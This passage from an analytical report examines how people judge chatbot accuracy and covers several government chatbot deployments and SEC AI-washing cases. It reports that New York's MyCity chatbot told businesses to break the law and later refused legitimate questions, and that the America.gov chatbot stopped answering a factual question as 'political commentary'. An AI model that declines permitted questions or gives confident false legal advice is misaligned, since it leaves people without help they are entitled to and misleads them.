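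Readers in the multiple-choice tests of Steyvers and colleagues overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions exaggerates the overestimate. The researchers spread the questions across levels of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better results would look overconfident on such a set even if they judged everyday answers well. The choice of questions explains less well why readers failed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

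When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right. The readers' own answers to the questions did not improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct a doubtful answer. A warning would be more useful to the shop owner, because she could look up the ordinance.

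Newer models still do not give such warnings reliably. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that their stated confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best at stating its confidence, though two models did better than the human tester. Readers can also be too doubtful. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%.

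People may also misjudge their own work with a model. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which 246 people used AI on 20 problems from a law school admission test. They scored three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by four points, and those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. The study compared them with past test-takers rather than a randomly chosen group working without AI, so it does not show how much of the overestimate came from using AI.

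### Causes and their limits

Experiments with random assignment can identify causes, unlike the stories about ELIZA and LaMDA. Participants were randomly assigned to watch the companion video, so the video is the best explanation for the difference in beliefs. The same reasoning applies to the length of an explanation and the description of a model, but not to self-projection, because participants' generosity was not randomly assigned.

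These experiments give only limited evidence that the same causes apply in other settings. All six of the larger experiments that measured beliefs about models recruited participants through Prolific, mostly or entirely in the United States, and paid them for a session that was often under 20 minutes. No single misjudgement of a model cost a participant more than about 50 cents. A shop owner facing a fine or a patient asking about a symptom might check a model's answer more carefully, or might want an answer too badly to check it. Longer experience could also change people's judgement, although He and colleagues found no sign that regular users predicted GPT-4o better.

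The models are also old, since most date from 2022 to 2024 and even GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. A current model would answer far more of Vafa and colleagues' questions correctly, so people would have fewer mistakes to misjudge. It is not known whether people could predict the mistakes that remained.

None of these experiments specifically recruited officials or investors, who also have colleagues, budgets and sales presentations to consider when they make decisions. An experiment on paid volunteers also cannot establish how common a belief is in the population; that requires a survey.

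## Surveys and interviews on public and political belief

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. They defined "AI chatbots", with examples such as ChatGPT and Claude, and asked people how much they trusted information from chatbots and five other sources. The four answers ranged from "not at all" to "very much", with "somewhat" second from the top. Each person was asked about two of six topics, so about a third of the sample answered on each. People who had never used a chatbot also answered.

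| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

More people trusted experts and online search than trusted chatbots, but chatbots had the trust of more people than newspapers and television or social media did. More people also trusted friends and family than trusted chatbots, except on climate change. The higher trust in online search is hard to interpret because search engines now show AI-generated summaries, so some people who trust a search engine may in effect be trusting a language model.

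Of the people surveyed, 77% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots, and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% must have agreed with both. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the average answer was 57.

About 93% of the sample had used a chatbot, and 73% of those, or about 68% of the whole sample, did so at least weekly. These figures are almost certainly too high for the UK as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, the website that supplied participants for most of the experiments on how people judge models, and 59% of their participants had a degree. Weekly use was only 35% in a survey by Ipsos for the BBC published two months later.

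The difference also affects the trust figures, because weekly users were much more trusting. Their odds of trusting chatbots on legal matters were 4.5 times those of other people. If only 35% of UK adults are weekly users and the sample is not unusual in any other way, then by a rough calculation about 58% of adults would trust chatbots on legal matters, which is still a majority but lower than 69%.

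### Comparing trust with accuracy

Enock and Margetts did not set out to measure how often chatbots are right about the law, so their results can't show whether too many people trust chatbots on legal matters. An accuracy figure would not settle the question either, because someone who trusts a chatbot "somewhat" might expect it to be right 60% of the time or 95% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by asking people for a probability.

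Estimates of chatbots' accuracy depend on how high a claim must score to count as accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasion by chatbots, includes truthfulness scores of up to 100 for 12,681 factual claims that chatbots made on 60 issues. Counting scores above 50 as accurate, 95.7% of the claims were accurate, but only 70% were with a pass mark of 90. The share scoring above 50 also varied by issue, from 83.5% to 99.3%. Although only 4.3% of all claims scored 50 or less, about a quarter of the 1,448 conversations contained at least one. More than half of these low-scoring claims scored exactly 50, which may mean that their truth was unclear.

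Someone who expected 19 claims in 20 to be accurate would therefore be right by the looser standard and too optimistic by the stricter one. Someone who expected a whole conversation to be free of doubtful claims would be disappointed about one time in four. These figures come from other conversations on other questions, so they don't show whether the British participants were right. Calling the shop owner's trust mistaken would require knowing what she expects and how often the chatbot she uses is right about questions like hers.

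The survey suggests that the 19% who trust chatbots "very much" on legal matters are the most likely to overrate them, especially on local rules that few websites discuss. The 31% who trust them little or not at all may be underrating them on ordinary questions about well-documented law. Weekly users trust chatbots more, but a survey taken at one time cannot show why. They may have learned from experience that the answers are usually right, in which case other people are too sceptical. Or people who were already trusting may use chatbots more and rarely notice the errors.

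### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is something people do, such as acting on an answer without checking it. One shop owner may say in a survey that she trusts chatbots "very much" and still look up the ordinance, while another who trusts them "not very much" may change the shift on a chatbot's word because it is late and she has nobody else to ask. Enock and Margetts similarly suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach. In their sample, 31% of weekly users turned to chatbots at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, although trust was lowest on personal relationships.

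People are also poor at predicting when they will use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI for a task with how often people actually did. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy" or to work out what day it will be two days after Monday, but 54% used it for the first and more than 21% for the second. Actual use was higher than stated use in all four categories of task. The gap was statistically significant for 8 of 12 easy tasks and 3 of 12 difficult ones.

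People can use AI without relying on it, since they can read a suggestion and reject it. But if people misjudge whether they will use a chatbot at all, their answers about how much they trust one may not reliably predict what they will do with its advice.

### Judges, therapists and teachers

Trusting a chatbot's information about the law is very different from accepting it as a judge. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about roles more directly. In May 2024 they asked the same questions of 825 US adults, recruited through Prolific, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain.

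In one question, people judged whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do each of 13 tasks at least as well as a skilled human. They could answer that the task requires subjective experience, that it does not, or that they did not know. The table gives the share who chose "requires" for eight of the tasks.

| Task | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist, giving emotional support and guidance | 68% | 43% |
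| Judge, making fair decisions about sentences | 61% | 33% |
| Writing a book that makes readers empathise deeply | 56% | 34% |
| Teacher, giving instruction, grades and feedback | 38% | 23% |
| Helping to run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
| Developing an important new scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Writing a bestselling novel | 26% | 16% |
| Growing very rich through financial decisions | 20% | 10% |

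These answers show what people think each job requires, not whether they think AI can do it, since someone could believe both that a good therapist needs subjective experience and that AI has it. Few people believed AI had it in 2024. When Dreksler and colleagues asked part of the public sample how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, the median answer was 5%, and three-quarters of people said 25% or less. Together, the two sets of answers imply that at least four in ten members of the public thought both that a therapist needs subjective experience and that AI probably lacked it. The minimum is a little over a third for judges and about one in eight for teachers.

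The task descriptions explain some of the pattern. The public was 30 percentage points more likely to say that subjective experience is needed to write a book that makes readers empathise than to write a bestselling novel. The therapist's description mentions emotional support and the judge's mentions fairness, while the teacher's is mostly a list of duties. A therapist described as someone who would "teach exercises for managing anxiety" might have scored closer to the teacher.

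The gap between the public's figures and the researchers' lower ones does not reliably show how far the public underrates AI, because the researchers are experts on machine learning, not on therapy or sentencing, and only 6% of those who received the invitation took part. A better test of the public's view would be to compare people treated by a model with people treated by a skilled therapist. If patients did as well with the model, anyone who had predicted otherwise because models lack feelings would have underrated them, though Weizenbaum's moral objection would still stand.

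### Belief in sentient AI

Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA had feelings was rare among his colleagues at Google. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, measures how common such beliefs are among the American public. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes its first waves, which covered 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023. The latest published results, from a wave in November and December 2024, are in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no results.

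In the 2024 wave, 17% of 1,099 adults said sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% said they do not, and 38% were not sure. When asked whether sentient AI is possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no, and 40% were not sure. The question about existing systems covered every kind of robot and AI, so the 17% did not necessarily have a chatbot in mind. Only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI.

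There is no measure of sentience to check these answers against, so nobody can show that the 17% are mistaken as they could with a wrong prediction about a model's accuracy. A definite yes still goes further than the evidence supports. Even Chalmers, who took the possibility seriously, thought it unlikely that the models of 2022 were sentient. Complete certainty that no AI is sentient would also be hard to defend, but people who answer "no" may only mean "probably not". The experiment with the companion video suggests that people who believe AI is sentient don't necessarily trust its answers.

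Pauketat and colleagues also gave the 2024 questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, using its representative sample option. Only 11% said sentient AI exists, and 64% said it does not. These respondents were also far more familiar with the technology than the other sample, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gaps, so adjusting a Prolific sample for these factors may not correct its results. This makes the rough correction to the British trust figures less reliable, and the same problem applies to the American answers about judges and therapists. In both cases, the ranking of topics or roles is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

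### Politicians and public servants

Surveys of the public contain too few officials to show what people in government believe. For *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024) interviewed 20 officials, 17 in Chile and three in Uruguay. Seven were political appointees who headed government institutions, and 13 were career public servants. The interviews lasted about an hour each and dealt with software that sorts and summarises citizens' comments on government plans. Most of the findings concern tools older than the latest language models.

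The politicians tended to see the software as neutral. One said such tools were "not interpreting, only processing data", and others expected them to remove the bias of officials who take notes at public meetings. Guridi and colleagues judge that the politicians were often overconfident. Even when discussing risks, they thought the software would still be better than people or that technical experts could easily fix it. None of the seven politicians mentioned errors in the software's analysis, whereas six of the 13 public servants did.

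Guridi and colleagues based this judgement on other research and did not measure the tools' accuracy. A politician who expects software to summarise 10,000 comments more fairly than a tired official could be right, and checking both summaries against a sample of the comments would test this. The belief that software does not interpret is easier to reject, because the software has to group different comments under one topic, and a different grouping could change the picture of what citizens want. One of the politicians who favoured the tools conceded that people can steer this grouping.

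The public servants expected to use the software themselves, and all 13 talked about reducing their workload. Nine wanted people to check the results, compared with one of the politicians. The software might also replace them, and those who had never used it insisted that machines should never do certain parts of the job. Some said that software could never replace human analysis. They may be underestimating what the tools can do, although part of their objection was about who should write public policy.

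The interviews are better evidence of how officials reason than of how common that reasoning is. The researchers first recruited contacts of one team member, who had worked in the Chilean government, and then found others through recommendations. With only seven politicians, one person's answer changes that group's result by about 14 percentage points. An interviewee who didn't mention errors in an hour's conversation may still know about them.

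Five of the seven politicians brought up the supplier's reputation, and five wanted outsiders to be able to repeat the analysis. But they also cared about how using the software would look. One said that technology has "a certain glamour" that appeals to politicians. A public servant said that, in another case, politicians rejected the software for a large consultation on education because they thought the teachers' unions would not accept it. They consulted fewer people and had staff analyse the answers by hand. Officials may therefore buy a tool they have not tested or reject one that works, so their beliefs about accuracy are a poor guide to which tools governments use.

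## Chatbots in public office

In October 2023, New York City opened a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about the rules they had to follow. Anyone could now ask the city the shop owner's question about changing a shift and get an instant reply. Press conferences, council hearings, audits and news investigations have since documented what officials promised, what the chatbot did and what evidence the city had. With such records, researchers can compare what officials believed about a system with how it performed, which they can rarely do with surveys and interviews.

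### New York City's MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot on 16 October as part of MyCity, a portal meant to bring the city's services together. The NYC Mayor's Office press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on how to avoid fines. At the launch, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, called the chatbot "your new executive assistant".

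Adams promised that the chatbot would give "accurate and correct information". According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event, he reasoned that it could not pick up misinformation from the internet because the city had limited it to pages the city knew to be accurate. Such systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for passages that match the question, then passes them to a language model with an instruction to answer from them. But accurate pages do not guarantee accurate answers. The search may return the wrong page, and the model may misread the right one or fill a gap from its training. If no retrieved passage mentions notice periods, a model can easily produce the sentence "there are no regulations".

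When reporters at the launch asked what the chatbot had cost, Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, said running costs would depend on use and offered to send the figure for spending so far. Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By October 2025, the city had spent more than $100 million on MyCity as a whole.

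#### The tests of March 2024

Five months after the launch, The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, published the results of a simple test. Reporters typed in questions that a business owner or landlord might ask, and compared the answers with the law. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a repost of the original article, includes these errors:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
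|---|---|---|
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
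| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |

Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the nonprofit Legal Services NYC, found the error about lockouts when she tried the chatbot. The shop owner would have received the answer about schedules.

The chatbot did not always give the same answer. One reporter got the right answer about housing vouchers, but ten staff members who asked the same question all got the wrong one. If the chatbot had been right half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000, so it was probably wrong much more often than right on this question.

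The error rate cannot be calculated from the article, because the newsrooms chose their questions and the article does not say how many they asked or how many were answered correctly. It is still strong evidence against the mayor's promise, because the questions were ordinary and Black described the housing rules involved as basic to the city's policy. A lawyer in any of the departments concerned could have written a similar test in an afternoon.

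#### The mayor's defence

Earlier that month, Kim had told a panel at New York Law School that trust was the most important thing when governments use AI, and that the chatbot had earned it. He brought up the Air Canada case and said it "can't happen to government", according to a recording described in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

After the investigation, Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. He argued that people develop technology by finding its faults through public use, and that only the fearful would run away from it (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an early online map service that had also made mistakes and improved. Such systems can improve, as they said, but a business owner who took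 her workers' tips on the chatbot's advice would have broken the law in the meantime, and the city could have found the same faults with invited testers.

The city also changed the warnings. The page had said that the chatbot provided official business information, with a small note that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new warning called it a beta product and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The city had advertised the chatbot as a guide to complying with regulations, and the new warning ruled out most of that use. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

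#### What evidence the city had

At a hearing in September 2024, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked Fraser whether anyone had tested the chatbot before the launch. He replied that there had been substantial in-house testing, and also "sentiment testing", in which members of the public tried the chatbot and gave their opinions of its look and feel (citymeetings.nyc, *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities*, 2024). When the chatbot launched, the city had not yet written its framework for evaluating AI tools. Writing it was one of the tasks in the plan Adams released that day.

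More than a year later, city auditors asked for the test records. Fraser's department, the Office of Technology and Innovation, supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary lacked the detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025). The city may have done more than it could document, but no public record from before the launch supports a promise of accuracy.

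Fraser told the council that his staff had looked up every time users had asked the questions in the news reports, and had found few errors beyond those already reported. This was potentially better evidence, because such a review would show how often ordinary users received the bad advice, but he gave no numbers. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), he also said that the chatbot had started on GPT-3.5, which he called a legacy version, and that the city had moved it to GPT-4 that summer.

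By 2025 the department was measuring accuracy every week and put it above 95%. The auditors recalculated the figures for August 2025 and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The department had divided by the number of exchanges it recorded, while the auditors divided by the number of questions users asked. The department's rate also left out answers that its staff had marked as having room for improvement.

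The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of them gave it a thumbs down. The auditors reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied, while the department reported negative feedback on about 2% of all responses. Neither percentage measures how accurate the answers were. The department's method also counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, and the auditors' percentage covers only the small group who chose to respond, which may include a disproportionate share of annoyed users.

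The auditors' own trials are more informative. When they asked twice about putting out a restaurant's rubbish, the chatbot first said it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful answer to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but answered when the wording was changed to "5 year old kid". Most of the failures the auditors describe in detail are refusals to answer legitimate questions. This fault is different from the confident illegal advice of 2024, and people with limited English would have met it more often than others.

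#### The decision to end it

At a January 2026 press conference about the city's $12 billion budget gap, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city could save money by cutting the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, which is about 0.004% of the gap. He acknowledged that saving this amount would not close the gap. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February.

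The mayor's spokeswoman said that a member of his transition team had seen the two newsrooms' reporting and suggested the cut. The newsrooms' best-known tests dated from March 2024, before the city replaced the model. The mayor's description, "functionally unusable", is also hard to reconcile with the auditors' accuracy figures for August 2025. The city may still have been right to close a service that few people used and whose answers users had to check. But the mayor's description resembles the underclaiming that Bowman found in research papers that treat failures of an old system as evidence about a newer one.

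### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, began building a similar chatbot in July 2023. The first version also used GPT-3.5 and drew its answers from official web pages. GDS tested it in five phases. The first three were internal, and in one exercise colleagues tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users then tried it, followed by 1,000 invited users. Experts checked a sample of the answers.

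In January 2024, two months before the New York investigation, the Government Digital Service (GDS) published *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*. The experts found that the chatbot's answers were not accurate enough for a government site and that a few contained invented information. GDS kept the chatbot closed to the general public and continued developing it. It also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A government that puts its name on a chatbot therefore gives people an extra reason to believe the answers, whatever their quality.

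Two larger pilots followed. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives their size:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false. GDS credits the improvement to its own data scientists and to better models. The chatbot now runs on Anthropic's Claude.

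The team also changed what happens when the system has no good answer. One component sorts incoming questions and can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous one. Another checks each reply before the user sees it. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) states the principle that a partial answer, or none, is better than a misleading one. Under these rules the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS opened it to users of the GOV.UK app, who then numbered 563,000, in May 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*).

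This is much better evidence of readiness than New York had, but GDS was evaluating its own chatbot. Its summary does not separate harmless omissions from errors that could lead someone to lose a benefit or be fined. GDS also did not compare the first version with ordinary search, because its measures of satisfaction with search were unsuitable. Whether 90% is good enough depends on the consequences of the other 10% and on how reliably a sample can show that the error rate is low.

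The British and American accuracy figures also cannot be compared directly. If GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of suitable questions and 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of suitable questions get an accurate answer. That is below the range New York's auditors gave for a chatbot the city later scrapped. The most likely reason is that GDS marks more strictly, since it fails answers that leave something out.

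User satisfaction was a poor guide to quality. Experts had judged the first version too inaccurate, yet nearly 70% of the 157 respondents to its user survey found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the survey of the app version, the figures were 73% and 64%, although accuracy had risen by at least 14 points from the earliest benchmark. The second survey had only 45 responses, so it could have missed a moderate change. Still, the similar satisfaction with both versions suggests that New York's sentiment testing could not have revealed its chatbot's errors.

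### Albania's Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as a help chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Its avatar was a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

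Diella was never legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires cabinet members to be natural persons, and the cabinet that the president approved did not include Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The decree therefore made a person answerable, as the Air Canada tribunal did with a company. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj objected that Albanian law still did not settle who would be accountable for such a system's particular actions.

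Doubts soon arose about whether Diella was doing the job at all. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still a chatbot in February 2026, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj knew of no public evidence that it had become a decision-making system. That month Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai. By then Bisha was suing the government, saying she had agreed to the use of her face and voice only for the help chatbot. The government replied that her claim had no basis.

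#### The corruption case

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other precautionary measures against senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors allege that officials rigged tenders in favour of a criminal group and took kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, along with two owners of technology companies.

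These are allegations, and as of August 2026 prosecutors were still investigating and had not indicted any of the accused, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

The case does not show how well the software works, but it does bear on Rama's promise, because the people who write the program's instructions, choose its data and maintain it can take bribes even though the program cannot. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a system no outsider can inspect might even make corruption safer, since someone could alter the code or training data to favour a bidder and leave no trace. This warning concerns a possible design, and the government had not published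 the details needed to confirm or refute it.

#### Rama's statement of November 2026

In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. He said technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the account published by the government's Media and Information Agency, also quotes him as saying that work on the new electronic procurement system was ready to start. Diella would combine each bidder's records from more than 40 public registers and supervise tasks such as drafting specifications and assessing bids.

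Fourteen months after Albania announced an AI minister, Diella, the system it was meant to work in did not yet exist. Rama said that contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. If the figures are right, Albania achieved this reduction before Diella had any part in procurement.

The new plan is more believable than the old promise because collecting a company's certificates from public registers is a definite task, and officials can check the result. Diella's first year does not show that AI cannot help with procurement, because nobody had tried using it for that.

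### Two American cases from 2026

The United States government launched a chatbot on its America.gov website on 29 September 2026. At first it contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election, saying that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result. A day later it declined to answer the same question, calling it political commentary, though it still rejected his claim about record inflation. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The first answer shows that the system could handle the question. Whether a public chatbot keeps giving an accurate answer can depend on its operator as much as on the model.

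In Kingsland, Georgia, the city manager, Lee Spell, used ChatGPT to draft local laws. In December 2025 he gave it proposed data centre rules from DeKalb, also in Georgia, and asked for a Kingsland version. The council later passed the ordinance unanimously, and one member praised the drafting without knowing that ChatGPT had done it. Residents then objected to a plan for a large technology park, and it emerged that Spell had not held a public hearing that state law required. He asked ChatGPT to reword a reply so that it did not sound as if the city had broken the law. Wilkins (2026) retells the story in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, based on chat logs that the publication Transformer obtained.

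That account does not show that the ordinance was badly written. Holding the hearing was Spell's job, and a better model would not have done it for him. The council member's praise is a small example of judging a law by its prose, but no matter who drafts a well-written text, a council can pass it without asking enough questions.

### Belief, display and procurement

Officials may put an unready system into public service because they believe it works, want to be seen launching it, or are bad at buying technology. More than one of these reasons can apply, but the records support some better than others.

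There is good evidence that Adams and Kim sincerely believed their claims about New York's chatbot. Both made promises of accuracy that any user could check, and Kim raised the Air Canada case in front of specialists. An official who knew about the errors would have been foolish to do either. Adams's confidence in the 2,000 official pages also resembles that of the Chilean and Uruguayan politicians who thought software merely processed information. But the chatbot's page warned of incorrect content even before the investigation, so somebody in the city government expected mistakes. After Adams admitted the errors, only a belief that the chatbot would improve could explain why he kept it online.

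Publicity best explains Diella's appointment. Rama announced the minister before there was a procurement system for it to run, and its most visible work was an appearance on a screen in parliament. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thinks the avatar distracted the opposition from arguing about the government's legitimacy. That is an interpretation of Rama's motives, but a similar display had been staged before. In 2023 Romania's prime minister held a supposedly live conversation with an "AI councillor" called Ion, which later turned out to have been staged. Publicity also played a part in New York's launch, since a mayor who wants to announce the first chatbot of its kind has a reason not to wait for test results. But publicity does not rule out testing. GDS held back GOV.UK Chat even though it is one of the British prime minister's showcase AI projects.

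New York's weak procurement is well documented. New York Focus' *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025) reports that, of the MyCity contractors it examined, the city chose nearly all without competition. Auditors found that the city had paid one company $2.5 million for planning work and could not produce the detailed plans and cost estimates due under the contracts. *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects* (Brennan, 2024) reports that the chatbot agreement with Microsoft was outside the public record and that Microsoft called the training data "proprietary to the vendor".

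These failings explain the missing paperwork, and perhaps the cost, better than they explain the wrong answers. A city can check whether a chatbot answers questions about the law on tips correctly without seeing the model's training data. GDS also rented a commercial model, and its experts found the errors by reading the answers, although the model's inner workings belonged to OpenAI. A contract could have helped by making payment depend on passing such a test, but New York's own technology staff led the chatbot's development and could have tested it without the supplier's help.

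The British comparison also makes it hard to blame the technology alone, because both governments started in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and official web pages. GDS had experts check the answers and treated a poor result as a reason to wait. There is no sign that anyone in New York set a minimum accuracy for the chatbot to reach before launch. The record doesn't show whether the city skipped this step out of confidence, haste or poor management.

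### Deployments that attract no attention

Public failures are easy to find because reporters look for them and opponents repeat them, while systems that work leave much less of a record. In 2025, 19 New York City agencies reported using 86 algorithmic tools, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *LL35* (2026), an annual list that covers many kinds of software besides language models. City & State (2026) lists five city offices that used ChatGPT for jobs such as drafting emails, suggesting interview questions and describing images for people who cannot see them. Such work attracts little publicity. Critics also consider the city's annual list incomplete, so the MyCity chatbot's failure is not enough to estimate what share of the city's AI tools failed.

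A lack of complaints doesn't prove that a chatbot works either, because most people who get a wrong answer about an unfamiliar rule can't tell that it's wrong. The MyCity chatbot had been open for five months before the newsrooms published their tests, and in that time the city collected praise from business owners. Governments may also be more willing to publish good evaluations than bad ones, which makes the unfavourable British report of 2024 unusually useful.

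The records contain little information about consequences. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on the New York chatbot's false advice. No one knows how many of its users would otherwise have found the right page, waited on the telephone or guessed. Researchers would have to pick tools at random from lists like New York's, test their answers, and track what people did next to learn how often public chatbots help or mislead.

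## What investors were told

New York's records do not show whether officials believed their promises about the MyCity chatbot. Investigations of companies sometimes leave less doubt, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares in the United States, can demand internal messages and compare them with what a company was telling investors at the time.

Several recent SEC cases concern AI washing, which means overstating to investors or customers what a company's AI does. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) traces the name to "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating a product's environmental benefits.

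### Presto's drive-through voice system

Presto Automation, a California company, earned most of its revenue from tablets that restaurant customers used to pay at the table. In 2021 it was preparing to go public by merging with Ventoux, a company that existed only for such a merger. Presto wanted investors to see it as an AI business with room to grow, so it promoted Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's January 2025 order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, found that Presto had misled investors about the system between November 2021 and May 2023. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

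Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech recognition owned and operated by another company, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology" in filings, although it only began developing its own in early 2022. One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto but did not disclose that Hi Auto's software ran every unit.

Presto's own version reached restaurants in September 2022. It handled an order in four steps:

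1. The customer spoke the order at the drive-through.
2. Speech recognition software turned the words into text.
3. A worker in the Philippines, India or another off-site location read the text on a screen and entered the order.
4. Software turned a confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

The system could not process an order without the third step, so people entered every one. Yet between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five registration statements, which companies file when they offer shares, that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants, with an AI component that could enter some orders alone. Workers still entered about 70% of orders with this version, at least until that December.

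The early software transcribed what the customer said, and people turned the words into an order. It was not a modern language model. A current model might do the second step well, but Presto's record is not evidence either way.

#### How "non-intervention" counted people

In investor presentations during 2022 and in January 2023, Presto also reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer. The January presentation added that "non-intervention" rates had consistently exceeded 95%. Presto used the two terms interchangeably, and both measured only whether restaurant staff had stepped in. If staff stepped in on five of every 100 orders, the non-intervention rate was 95%, even if workers abroad had typed in all the others.

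By late 2023 one could give three very different rates for Presto's own technology:

| Orders completed without help from | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| Restaurant staff, average across restaurants | 85% |
| Off-site workers, advanced version | About 30% |
| Off-site workers, original version | 0% |

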